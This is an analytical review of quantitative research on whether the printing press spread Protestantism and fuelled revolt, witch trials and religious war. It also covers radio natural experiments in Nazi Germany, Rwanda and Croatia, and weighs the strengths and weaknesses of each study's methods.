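Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini extend the causal chain back from printing to public clocks, because clockmakers and printers needed similar skills. About 60 percent of medieval and Renaissance clockmakers had been smiths, as had Gutenberg. A town that could maintain a public clock in 1450 was therefore well placed to run a press a few decades later.

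Towns did not adopt clocks at random either, so the study uses solar eclipses as an instrument for clocks. Places that saw more than one eclipse within a century, between 800 and 1283, had more reason to take an interest in astronomy. Astronomy led to astrolabes, devices for measuring the positions of stars, and astrolabes led to mechanical clocks. The statistical link between eclipses and clocks is stronger than the link between Mainz and presses.

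In a study of 764 cities, Boerner and colleagues find that cities with a clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to get a press by 1500, depending on the method. Cities with a press were 33 points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 42 points in 1560 and 36 points in 1600. Clocks seem to have affected religion mostly through printing. Estimates of a direct effect vary with the method, and the researchers do not interpret them as causal.

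The study appears to offer only limited confirmation of Rubin's result, since it shares an author with the earlier work and takes its data on presses and religion from there. The eclipses help less than one might hope, because the final step includes clocks alongside presses and so still relies on distance from Mainz to identify the effect of a press on religion. The new figures also show no steady decline over the century, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the fall from 52.1 to 28.7.

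In some tests, distance from Mainz, the instrument, does not reliably predict whether a city had a press. Boerner and colleagues group their cities by country because cities in the same country are not independent, but this leaves only 19 groups, and with so few, standard errors can be too small. When they correct for this in their preliminary checks, the relation between distance from Mainz and having a press is no longer distinguishable from chance. In a separate set of 126 cities in the German-speaking lands, the relation disappears and changes sign, so they do not estimate the effect of presses on religion there. This is a serious weakness because most of the religious variation was in Germany. Rubin's draft did report broadly similar results for German-speaking regions, though with a weaker instrument than for Europe as a whole.

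### Zhao's case against distance

An instrument of this kind relies on the assumption that an idea or a craft spreads from its birthplace to nearer places first. Zhao doubts that early modern ideas travelled this way. Rubin uses distance from Mainz, but most of Zhao's evidence concerns distance from Wittenberg, which economists have used as an instrument for Protestantism. The two instruments share the same logic, but the Mainz instrument could be valid even if the Wittenberg one is not.

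Between 1517 and 1530, 63 European cities printed something by or about Luther. Zhao finds no relation between a city's distance from Wittenberg and the year it first published Luther, with or without adjustments for factors such as whether it had a university or an existing press. If his ideas had spread outward from Wittenberg, closer cities should have published him earlier.

Luther's pamphlets often reached distant printers quickly. The sample of 904 editions contains 357 titles, 186 of which appeared in more than one city. Most of these 186 appeared both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and farther away, and in 83 percent of those cases printers in both areas issued the title in the same year. The average delay for the more distant cities was about a month.

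The catalogues give years and not months, so the tests would miss an outward spread that crossed Germany in a few weeks. They also include only cities that printed Luther at some point, so we learn little from them about places that never did. Quick reprinting is what we would expect if presses mattered. Luther's work could appear in Basel within weeks because Basel had printers. So although Zhao's finding counts against using distance as an instrument, it lends some support to the view that the press was a cause.

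Zhao replies that access to Luther's ideas may have done little to determine which cities became Protestant. By about 1525, when the first territories officially became Protestant, printers in 27 cities had issued at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets, and few people in the Empire can have been out of their reach. Protestant and Catholic cities would then have differed in how they responded to the ideas, rather than in whether they had heard them.

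Zhao's statistical argument is more damaging. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Zhao reran that regression 25 times, each time replacing Wittenberg with another place. Some of the places had a role in the Reformation and others were arbitrary, such as a point in the Black Forest, or Trier, which Zhao chose because Karl Marx was born there. Twenty-four of the 25 regressions gave a statistically significant result. Closeness to Rome predicted Protestantism, with a standardised effect more than three times that of closeness to Wittenberg. Closeness to Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, also predicted Protestantism.

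Distance from Rome can correlate with religion because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring places to resemble each other. If the north of a country is Protestant and the south is Catholic, distance from Rome will correlate with religion even if it had no effect on religion, because both vary from north to south.

Simulations show how common the problem could be. Zhao draws a square to represent Germany and picks a true centre at random. The outcome at each of 1,000 places depends only on distance from that centre. Zhao then picks a false centre, also at random, and tests whether distance from it appears to matter. Distance from the false centre is significant at the 5 percent level in 94 percent of 100,000 trials. Even with 50 true centres, it is significant at the stricter 1 percent level in 60 percent of trials.

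These rates probably overstate the danger for Rubin's study, because the simulated outcomes contain no random noise and the basic regression includes no other variables. When Zhao adds distance from the true centre, distance from the false one is no longer significant. Rubin includes distance from Wittenberg and Zürich and adjusts for region. That should remove much of the broad geographical pattern, but only if those cities are the right centres. Zhao's placebo results suggest that Wittenberg may not be.

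Zhao points out that printing had reached more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries by 1480. With printing so widespread, distance from Mainz, where it began, should no longer have mattered much by 1500. Rubin's data show that it still did, at least across Europe as a whole. It is hard to tell from geography alone whether this reflects Gutenberg's trade secrets or the Rhineland's general tendency to be rich and urban, with many customers. Zhao also mentions recent work arguing that an instrument's F-statistic, the usual measure of its strength, should be about 100, rather than the 10 suggested by an older rule of thumb. The F-statistic for Rubin's instrument is between 11 and 14.

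Boerner and colleagues had tested for autocorrelation two years earlier. They found little sign of it in the steps that predict clocks and presses. In the final step, which predicts religion, their measure was acceptable for 1530 but exceeded the usual warning level for 1560 and 1600. They caution that the test is not fully suited to that kind of regression. Their check therefore partly answers Zhao's objection for 1530, but not for 1560 or 1600.

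The plain association between printing and Protestantism, 9 to 11 points in 1560 and 1600, does not use distance from Mainz as an instrument, so Zhao's main objection does not apply to it. Unmeasured differences between cities might still bias it. The headline figure of 29 points or more depends on an assumption that now looks doubtful, and it would be unwise to quote it as the effect of the press without saying so.

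### Competition between printers

*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) uses data from 1454 to 1600 on how many printing firms each city had and what they printed, instead of relying on distance. Many cities had one printer with a local monopoly, while others had several competing printers. Moving books between cities was expensive, so printers faced little competition from elsewhere.

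Dittmar and Seabold measure the content of books by their titles, which in this period described a book's argument and averaged more than 140 characters. They compare the wording of the titles, as researchers now do with social media posts, and score each one as closer to Protestant or Catholic language. This is better than recording only whether a city had a press, because presses could also print Catholic material such as indulgences.

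In their summary for the LSE Business Review, the researchers report that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were competing just before Luther's intervention. When one more firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent. Printers who could no longer make much from the same books as their neighbours looked for something different to sell, and Luther's writings were different and sold well. A lone printer living on orders from the local bishop probably had less reason to risk printing them.

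Printers may have settled where readers already wanted radical books, in which case demand would explain both the competition and the content. Dittmar and Seabold address this by looking at printers' deaths. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* traces the effect of these deaths using yearly records of more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities. When an owner-manager died early, his firm's output dropped sharply, but new firms entered the market, and competition in the city rose and stayed higher. A city could therefore gain competing printers for reasons unrelated to its religious mood. Dittmar and Seabold find that the links between competition, content and later changes in city institutions remain when they use only this accidental variation.

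A printer's death is more plausibly a chance event than a city's distance from Mainz. But an epidemic that killed a printer would also have killed priests and parishioners, and fear of dying might have changed a town's religion even without printing. Isolated deaths are therefore much more convincing evidence of printing's effect than clusters of deaths.

The institutional changes in this research are new city laws that committed cities to public schooling and welfare for the poor. The Church had been the main provider of welfare, so these laws took over one of its functions. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, find that cities with such laws later attracted and produced more educated people and grew faster. This was a mild upheaval, in which the Church lost authority in an orderly way through legislation, so evidence for a link between print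 and religious war has to come from other sources.

Cities with the same printing technology produced different books depending on how many people owned presses, so there may be no single "effect of the press". A study that compares cities with and without a press estimates an average across cities with different numbers of owners, and that average may not match the effect in any of them.

### Why a Protestant city is not a persuasion rate

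None of these figures measures how many people changed their minds. If a third of cities would have turned Protestant without a press, the estimate of 29 points gives a persuasion rate of 0.29/0.67, or 43 percent. But this is a percentage of cities, so it can't be compared directly with the 10 to 20 percent that economists find for partisan news, which is a percentage of people.

Suppose a town of 5,000 people has a council of 24, evenly split over whether to appoint a Lutheran preacher. If one more member converts, the council appoints the preacher and the data count the town as Protestant, whether 400 residents agree or 4,000. In a town with a hostile council, persuasion may win over many residents without changing how the data classify the town.

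Official religion did not always match private belief. Protestant ideas were popular in Bohemia, which stayed nominally Catholic, in some cases by compulsion. Rubin counts Augsburg as Protestant by 1600, but Catholics made up about three in ten of the city's combined Lutheran and Catholic population in 1645. Becker and colleagues note that princes sometimes rejected and sometimes imposed Protestantism against the popular will. Frederick the Wise seems to have remained a devout Catholic with an enormous collection of relics. He protected Luther at least partly to keep the pope out of Saxon affairs.

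After the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, rulers in much of the Empire had the right to set the religion of their lands. Boerner and colleagues saw the effect of this in a more detailed set of German data, covering some 2,000 mostly small places. Only one of the 38 political units in the data contained both places that had turned Protestant and places that never had, and that unit was the group of independent cities rather than a real territory. Everywhere else, the ruler had chosen for everyone. The researchers argue that this is less of a problem for the larger cities in their main analysis, because some had no local ruler and others were big enough to influence the ruler's decision.

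If a prince imposes a new church on ten towns, counting that one decision as ten makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rubin allows for this by grouping cities by territory. When Boerner and colleagues group by territory instead of by country, their estimates for 1560 and 1600 are no longer statistically significant at the usual levels.

The exposure half of the persuasion-rate formula also fails, because a press in town is a poor guide to who received the message. Pedlars and travellers carried pamphlets to places without a press, and many residents of printing towns never read any. Rubin gets broadly similar results when replacing "a press in this city" with "a press within 10 or 20 miles", which suggests that exposure extended beyond the cities that had presses.

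For the study of political instability, the city-level measure may be the more useful one, because a change of official religion meant that the old clergy lost their privileges and the town took or destroyed the Church's property. But the measure cannot be compared with the result of an experiment in which a message moved the average reader's views by a few points.

### Preachers, students and Luther's letters

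Scribner saw no mass support for the Reformation as such, so he thought a city's religion depended on "strategic individuals", meaning leaders and militants. If so few people could decide the outcome, how they came to their views matters a great deal. Becker and colleagues describe research that follows these people through their social ties.

Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff studied 457 cities in the Holy Roman Empire between 1523 and 1545 and counted the students each had sent to particular universities. These included Wittenberg and Basel, which were centres of reform, and Cologne and Louvain, which were openly hostile to it. Cities with more students at the reforming universities tended to turn Protestant, perhaps because the students came home with new convictions and with friends who shared them. In 2020 Sascha Becker, Yuan Hsiao, Pfaff and Rubin traced cities' ties to Luther himself through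 his letters, his visits and the students who came to Wittenberg. Cities with such ties were more likely to adopt the Reformation.

Neither result rules out a role for printing. The direction of influence is also unclear. Luther wrote to people who were already interested, and a family drawn to reform might well choose Wittenberg for its son. A city's ties to Luther may therefore have helped convert it, or they may reflect an interest in reform that it already had. Rubin faced the same problem with presses, but he could use each city's distance from Mainz to address it, and there is no comparable measure for letters.

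Scribner argues that the new ideas spread among ordinary people as well as leaders mainly through conversation, preaching and reading aloud. He was struck by how fast they spread, producing a major upheaval within a few months. Most people could not read, so they had almost no other way to learn of the ideas. According to Zhao, preachers usually went where people already wanted to hear them, which means that the news had often arrived some other way first.

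Word of mouth is difficult to separate from print, because so much of the talk was about printed matter. A typical pamphlet had around eight pages, and its author expected it to be read aloud. Rubin cites a description of pedlars selling broadsheets, single printed sheets with a picture and often an insult to the pope. The pedlar called out the title to attract buyers. People who could not read looked at the picture, found a bystander to read them the rest, and then talked about it. Luther wrote many of his pamphlets to support preachers' arguments. Studies that credit sermons may well be describing the same events as studies that credit the press.

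Cologne had many presses but stayed Catholic, which shows that personal influence and printing could have opposing effects. Its printers issued 26 of the religious pamphlets in Rubin's count for 1517 to 1530, but the city had an archbishop and a university openly hostile to reform.

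## Evidence linking print to revolt, persecution and religious war

Even if print spread Protestantism, as Rubin's estimates suggest, there is much less evidence that it caused revolt, persecution or war.

The second claim can be much weaker even if the first is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that print raised the chance of a lasting split in the Church from 20 to 80 percent, and that a split raised the chance of a major European war in the following century from 60 to 90 percent. Print then raised the chance of war by 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. This is much less than the 60 points it added to the chance of a split, because Europe would probably have had a major war anyway.

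Searches of the economic and historical literature found no direct estimate of the press's effect on war or revolt. Such an estimate would compare the number of risings or battles in places with presses and in similar places without them, much as economists later did for radio and the killings in Rwanda. *The Economic Legacy of Warfare* (Cassidy, Dincecco and Onorato, 2016) provides data for an attempt. It maps more than 600 early modern European conflicts, though its purpose was to study war's effect on later economic growth. One difficulty is that armies often fight far from where a quarrel began. In 1631, for example, a Swedish army beat the emperor's forces at Breitenfeld, just outside the printing centre of Leipzig, but the battle's location is not evidence that reading had made people in Leipzig more willing to fight.

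### Witch trials and the *Malleus maleficarum*

The closest quantitative evidence concerns persecution. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed around 45,000. People had believed in witches for centuries, but in the fifteenth century some theologians began to argue that witches had made pacts with the devil and belonged to an organised conspiracy against Christian society. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed guide to hunting witches. He explained how to investigate, interrogate and convict suspects, and urged secular judges to do so using torture and hearsay.

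The sociologists Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) tested whether printing this manual helped to spread the trials. Their data cover 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1679, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. They model the probability p that a city holds its first trial in a given year, roughly as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁M + b₂M′ + b₃T + b₄T′ + other factors

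M is the number of editions of the *Malleus* printed anywhere in the previous ten years. M′ counts the same editions but gives more weight to those from nearby cities. T and T′ are the corresponding counts of people tried for witchcraft. The starting level a varies between cities, and a city leaves the data after its first trial. The other factors include trade links, religious battles, weather and type of government.

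The odds of a first trial were 29.7 percent higher when printers had issued 2.8 editions in the previous decade rather than the average of 1.1. This is a modest effect on a rare event. If the cities that held trials had begun them at an even pace, about five would have started each decade, and a 30 percent increase would have added one or two.

Other cities seem to have had more influence than the book. Trials in other cities made a city's first trial more likely only if they were nearby. Cities with strong trade links to other well-connected cities were also much more likely to start holding trials. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds by nearly 12. (The researchers reported an increase of 1,182 percent, but their coefficient of 2.47 implies 1,082 percent.) Magistrates who had read that witches threatened their town may have waited until they saw a neighbouring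 council act.

The evidence for the book's influence has a serious weakness. M is the same for every city in a given year, so its effect comes from comparing periods. Printers issued the *Malleus* in two bursts, from 1487 to 1520 and from 1574 to 1620, and anything else that made persecution more common then could produce the same association. M′ might have helped, because it takes into account each city's distance from the printers, but the study found no relation between trials and distance from the places of publication. The researchers reply that books were easy to transport, which is true but also means that they cannot use distance to separate the book's influence from the general mood of the time.

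Printers may also have reissued the manual because they expected it to sell. Doten-Snitker and colleagues point out that only five of the nine cities where printers issued it held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. Local demand alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reissues, but printers sold to readers well beyond their cities.

Individual cases suggest that officials used Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus Maleficarum*. Nuremberg's council consulted it when weighing witchcraft charges in 1489, and authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the early 1580s. But persecution could begin without it. In 1484, three years before Kramer published it, his investigation in Ravensburg led to the execution of two women.

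In the study, members of the Hanseatic League also had 82 percent lower odds of starting trials, perhaps because their merchant governments employed lawyers who distrusted Kramer's methods. These cities also lay farther from the places that printed the book and from the main religious conflicts, which may explain part of the difference. Free and imperial cities, which were also largely self-governing, had much higher odds. Bad weather, which some historians think led people to look for scapegoats, made no measurable difference in the cities studied, although the data leave out villages.

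The witch trials are the best quantitative case for a link between print and political instability, because the outcome being measured is persecution. But they are a poor model of mass persuasion, because Kramer mainly needed to convince magistrates, who could order arrests.

### The Peasants' War

The Peasants' War is the violent upheaval that best fits the timing of the pamphlets. Bagchi reports in *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion* that printers issued 390 editions of Luther's works in 1523, up from 275 in 1520. The first risings came in 1524, and by the spring of 1525 peasant armies controlled large parts of southern and central Germany.

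The church historian Thomas Kaufmann makes the strongest claim for print in *Der Bauernkrieg* (2024), arguing that printed works set off the Peasants' War and shaped its course. He gives the central role to the Twelve Articles, a list of demands from Memmingen in Upper Swabia, and to the Memmingen federal ordinance. He writes that there would have been no war without their rapid spread in print.

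Scholars generally credit the Twelve Articles to two Memmingen townsmen, Sebastian Lotzer and Christoph Schappeler, who compiled them between 24 February and 3 March 1525. The Articles asked for the right of villages to appoint their own preachers, for access to hunting, fishing and grazing, and for an end to serfdom, and cited the Bible in support. The Folger Shakespeare Library catalogues a surviving copy of only 12 pages. Malcolm Gaskill, reviewing *Summer of Fire and Blood*, a recent history of the German Peasants' War, in the London Review of Books, puts the number of printed copies at 25,000.

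The Articles cannot have started the first risings, because the revolt had already begun by then. In the summer of 1524, serfs at Stühlingen in the Black Forest rose after a countess made them collect snail shells for her court to use as thread bobbins. They drew up 62 complaints about their lords. At Christmas, peasants began to meet at Baltringen, near Ulm. Blickle's *Bauernkrieg in Oberschwaben* describes how these meetings grew into a band of about 10,000.

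They may still explain how local risings became one war. In *Der „deutsche Bauernkrieg“*, an outline of the research behind his book, Kaufmann observes that printing played no part in the peasant revolts of the preceding decades. The Articles claimed to represent all the Empire's peasants, although he doubts that peasants wrote them. Communities that had never met signed up to the same text, and in his view this created the united peasantry that the Articles claimed to represent.

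This account relies more on coordination than on persuasion. Peasants already disliked serfdom, but a shared list of demands gave them evidence that many others would rebel, which is what matters in Granovetter's threshold model. Very cheap print could therefore make a revolt much larger without changing many opinions about the lords.

Reviewing Kaufmann's book in *Der Bauernkrieg*, Martina Fuchs (2026) accepts that print helped the revolt to spread but not that it caused the war. She notes that most of the roughly 250 printed works about the war came from supporters of the Reformation or criticised the peasants. Luther, who condemned the rebels, was the most printed author among them. If the number of editions had determined influence, the authorities should have had the advantage.

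The historian Lyndal Roper explains the revolt's spread mainly through the movement of people and news. In *Turbulence and the German Peasants' War of 1524–6* (2025), she argues that printed ideas alone cannot explain a revolt whose participants were largely illiterate. Bagchi reports estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of people in the Empire could read. Roper uses interrogations and chronicles to reconstruct how news travelled in rough circles about 20 to 30 kilometres across, often the distance to the nearest market. In one case, villagers rang their church bells after hearing a rumour that a count was about to seize the peasants' animals, and a man rode from place to place asking for help. People from different lordships then joined bands of marchers, some for a night and others for the whole campaign.

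Roper's evidence weakens the claim that the war depended on reading, but print may still have played a part. Someone who could read could recite the Articles to a crowd, and peasant bands used the Articles' language in letters demanding that towns join them. Gaskill quotes Roper's remark that people could hold the Articles in their hands and point to each demand. One messenger with a pamphlet could give the same programme to village after village.

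Print does little to explain where peasants revolted. *The Revolution of 1525*, from German History in Documents and Images, traces the causes to the agrarian depression of the late Middle Ages, which weakened lords and strengthened village self-government. The revolt was strongest where villages had gained some power and wanted more. Switzerland, where villages had largely achieved self-government, stayed out of it. Bavaria, which had strong rulers, also stayed out, although it lay next to Augsburg, where printers published the peasants' Twelve Articles. But Bavaria's dukes had banned Luther's teachings in 1522, so their strict rule may have kept out both the pamphlets and the revolt.

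The grievances were older than the pamphlets, and similar grievances had led to revolts before. Schwerhoff argues in *Auf dem Weg zum Bauernkrieg* that the Reformation gave previously fragmented movements a common direction. That seems the most plausible role for print too. Print probably made the revolt larger and faster, but how much can't be measured from a single war.

The peasants lost all but one of their pitched battles. Roper's book, extracted in Literary Hub as *How the German Peasants’ War Exposed 16th-Century Europe’s Fragile Foundations*, puts the number killed at between 70,000 and 100,000, perhaps 1 percent of the population in the affected area. The economic damage may have lasted for generations. *The Long-Run Effects of Popular Uprisings* (Wahl, 2025) compares construction in towns inside and outside the conflict zone, using records from 1225 to 1825. Building fell in the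 zone after the war and stayed lower, although only the southern part showed a significant decline. The study provides no evidence about what caused the revolt.

### From changed beliefs to religious war

The defeat of the peasants left the future of the Reformation largely to princes and city councils. An essay in The Conversation argues that Luther's siding with the princes turned a grassroots movement into "an act of state". Fuchs notes that the war strengthened the princes' authority, which in many cases helped them impose the new faith.

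Princes had material reasons to support the Reformation. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) argues that rulers had long given the Catholic Church money and privileges in return for legitimizing their power. Once Protestant clergy offered the same service, rulers could get it for less. Many closed monasteries and took their wealth. The paper also finds that graduates of Protestant universities increasingly chose secular careers over the Church, and that construction in Protestant territories shifted from churches towards palaces and administrative buildings.

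This wealth gave both sides something to fight over. A prince who had closed a monastery risked losing its land if the Catholics won. Protestant princes and cities formed the Schmalkaldic League in 1531 to defend one another, and in the following years Catholic claimants sued League members over church property. In 1629, more than a decade into the Thirty Years' War, the emperor ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. The order alarmed even Protestant princes who had stayed out of the fighting. Pamphlets may have helped convert such rulers or their subjects, but disputes over land could continue long after the pamphlets were no longer read.

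The Ottoman advance into central Europe affected when Protestants and Catholics fought. Murat Iyigun, in *Luther and Suleyman* (2008), used records of violent conflicts from 1401 to 1700 and found that the two sides fought less when the Ottomans were more active in Europe. Around the start of the sixteenth century, Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by roughly a quarter. Emperor Charles V needed money and soldiers from Protestant princes, so he agreed to a religious truce in 1532. He made peace with France in 1544, reached a truce with the Ottomans in 1545 and attacked the Protestant Schmalkaldic League in 1546.

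That war began 29 years after Luther issued his theses. The French Wars of Religion began in 1562, 45 years after the theses, and the Thirty Years' War in 1618, 101 years after. Some fighting came sooner, such as the 1531 war between Catholic and Protestant Swiss cantons. But someone who looked for violence only in the ten years after 1517 would have found the Peasants' War and missed most of the religious wars.

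Print may have contributed to a war even after a long delay, because the religious division it helped to create lasted for generations. But a long delay also gives other causes more time to act. In France, the death of Henry II in 1559 left the crown to his young sons while powerful noble families competed for control. In the Empire, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 held off a general religious war for 63 years, even though printing continued. Print can hardly explain why peace lasted until 1618 and then collapsed, unless its use changed around then.

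### The Hussites and Venice

Bohemia had a major religious war before Gutenberg built his press. After the Church burned Jan Hus, his followers rebelled in Prague in 1419, threw several town councillors from a window and fought until 1434. They defeated a series of crusades, and in 1436 the Church accepted a compromise that let ordinary worshippers in Bohemia receive the wine at communion. The movement relied on preaching, songs and handwritten texts, which shows that neither religious war nor the survival of a dissenting church required print.

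The Hussites never divided the rest of Europe, while Luther's ideas reached Basel in print within weeks. Print may have turned what would have been a regional conflict into a continental one. But Bohemia's older divisions also mattered to the later wars. The Thirty Years' War began in Prague in 1618, when Protestant nobles threw two of the Habsburg king's governors and a secretary from a castle window.

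Venice printed more than any other city in Europe before 1500, yet it stayed Catholic and had no religious war at home. Its printers supplied a large export trade in scholarly and religious books, which gave them strong reason to stay on good terms with the Church.

Luther's works reached Venice too, and the city had Protestant sympathisers, but they had no ruler like Frederick the Wise to protect them. The Venetian government already had considerable control over the local clergy, so it stood to gain less from a break with Rome than a German prince did. In 1547 it helped set up an Inquisition tribunal in the city, and Venetian nobles attended its sessions.

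## Natural experiments with radio, television and the internet

The records for radio are far better than those for early print. Researchers know where the transmitters stood, how each district voted and, in one case, how many people in each village took part in mass killing. So they can check whether places where people heard a message became more extreme or more violent than similar places where they did not.

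### How terrain and roll-out determine exposure

Many of these natural experiments rely on hills that block a signal. Software called the Irregular Terrain Model estimates signal strength in thousands of places from each transmitter's position and power and the shape of the land.

Broadcasters usually put transmitters near big cities, where politics differs from the countryside, so simply comparing places with strong and weak signals would mislead. One remedy is to calculate each place's signal twice, once over the real landscape and once over imaginary flat ground. Places with the same flat-ground signal but different real signals differ in reception only because of the hills.

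When a new medium arrives in stages, researchers can also compare the change in places that get it with the change over the same years in places that don't have it yet. This removes the effect of fixed differences between places, but it assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Both methods work only if people tune in and if hills or the roll-out affect politics only through the broadcasts. Researchers often check that the signal does not predict the results of elections held before the station carried any politics.

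### German radio before and after January 1933

German radio carried little politics until 1929, when the Weimar government introduced news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations and used them for their own propaganda. Germany held its last partly competitive election five weeks after the appointment.

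*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 900 districts, using signal strength to predict the share of households with a radio subscription. That share averaged about 19 percent in 1931 and 27 percent in 1933. Where it was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote share grew by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930, but by one point more between November 1932 and March 1933.

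Scaled up to the whole country, these estimates suggest that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2 percent, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. Assuming that four voters listened per subscription, the persuasion rates were 36.8 percent for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' message in 1933.

The study's main weakness is that much of Germany is flat, so hills alone did not create enough variation in the radio signal. Adena and colleagues also had to rely on distance from transmitters, adjusting for population, region, distance from large cities and earlier voting. Their checks are fairly reassuring. The signal did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, before the political news began. The effect also changed sign in 1933 whichever year's signal they used, which a fixed difference between well-connected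 and remote districts could not explain.

Differences between districts that changed over time could distort the comparison. Districts where Nazi support had grown slowly before 1933 had more voters left for the party to win, and Nazi terror may have hit cities and the countryside unequally.

It is also unclear how much Nazi propaganda contributed to the 1933 result, because anti-Nazi news ended when the propaganda began. If the earlier effect of 1.8 points had simply worn off once that news stopped, the Nazi vote would have risen by about 1.8 points in the better-connected districts, but it rose by only one point. Nazi broadcasts may therefore have won over few voters in those five weeks, and the 2.9 points are best read as the effect of changing who controlled the radio.

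Hitler came to power through negotiations among conservative politicians who hoped to contain him, not because of radio. His party had won 33.1 percent of the vote in November 1932 without access to radio. In March 1933, the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won about 52 percent. With 2.9 points fewer, they would have lost that majority, but by then they had arrested the Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties.

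In the same study, in cities where the 1937 radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, the authorities deported 21 percent more Jews in the years before 1942, when local denunciations still drove many cases. Residents of those cities also sent 22 percent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The signal had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised them.

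These averages combine opposite effects. Adena and colleagues compared cities where Jews had suffered pogroms during the Black Death with cities that had Jewish communities at the time but no pogroms. Radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average in the cities with pogroms, but in the others a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to think worse of the regime, and some may have hidden Jewish neighbours.

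A pogrom in 1349 is an indirect measure of attitudes six centuries later, and frightening broadcasts might also have led more Jews to emigrate before the deportations. But emigration would not explain the drop in letters. The drop also can't be explained by antisemites learning from the radio that they could act safely, since that would not make anyone less hostile. Some listeners seem to have changed their minds, with some becoming more hostile to Jews and others less.

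### Rwanda and the limits of reception maps

Hutu extremists founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. Its music and gossip soon made it the country's most popular station. After the assassination of the Hutu president in April 1994, it effectively became the voice of the new government and called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. At least half a million people died in about three months.

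In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate how much the station RTLM contributed to the 1994 genocide. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each village. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by other individuals. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a village with reception raised participation by 12 to 13 percent. Nationwide, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM.

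Militia members make up 22,000 of these, nearly 30 percent of all militia members prosecuted. The remaining 29,000 were other individuals, about 7 percent of the non-militia members prosecuted. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 16,000 of the militia members to radio reception in neighbouring villages and only 6,000 to reception in their own village. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the effect spread between villages because the station won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

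The evidence from RTLM radio in Rwanda is the best we have that a mass medium can cause political violence on a large scale. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, the lawyer Danning (2018) doubts that the reception map shows who heard the broadcasts. According to the map, about 20 percent of the population had reception, yet 34 percent of households had owned a radio in 1991. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe men taking portable radios to the fields, and most Rwandan farmland lies on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. People also listened in bars and at neighbours' houses. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then came down and told everyone the news.

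These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they don't readily explain why the study found an effect. Random differences between measured reception and what people heard would usually make a real effect look smaller. A more damaging possibility is that reception was related to something else that affected violence. For example, a hill that blocks a radio signal may also slow down a militia. Yanagizawa-Drott partly addresses this by showing that reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence.

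Danning also tested whether the radio data improved predictions of violence. He repeatedly fitted the statistical model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict violence in the rest. The model correctly identified the more violent of two randomly chosen villages 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without them. For violence by individuals, adding the radio data raised the success rate from 63.5 to 64.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

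This test could easily miss a modest effect. If violence roughly follows a bell curve, a factor that explains an extra 0.5 percent of the variation between villages would raise a success rate of 64.4 percent to only about 64.6 percent. Even so, a result that disappears under a different test deserves some caution. Danning reports that another researcher also found no significant relation between radio and killing when analysing the same data for larger administrative units.

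The timing also limits how much of the violence radio can explain. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also points out that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. In one commune, the violence started almost two weeks after the assassination, the day after the country's new president visited. These findings are compatible with an estimate that attributes 10 percent of participation to radio and the rest to other causes.

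### Serbian radio in Croatia

Broadcasts can inflame people they were not meant to reach. In the 2000s, Serbian public radio still promoted Serbian nationalism, and its signal reached Croatian villages across the border that had been at war with Serbs in the 1990s. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) drove to 139 of these villages and tested the reception near the church or war memorial with a portable receiver. In villages where they could pick up Serbian public radio, extreme Croatian nationalist parties had won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in 2007, against a baseline of about 7 percent. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common there.

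The persuasion rate was only 3 to 4 percent, and the effect worked against the broadcaster, since Croats who heard Serbian nationalism on the air became more nationalist about Croatia. The moderate nationalist party lost votes where the signal was available, so the electorate seems to have polarized.

Only 16 villages had reception, which is a small sample for any estimate. The receiver was also a crude test of reception, because in a small street survey, 56 percent of people in villages classed as having no reception said they could get Serbian radio. On the other hand, reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on voting.

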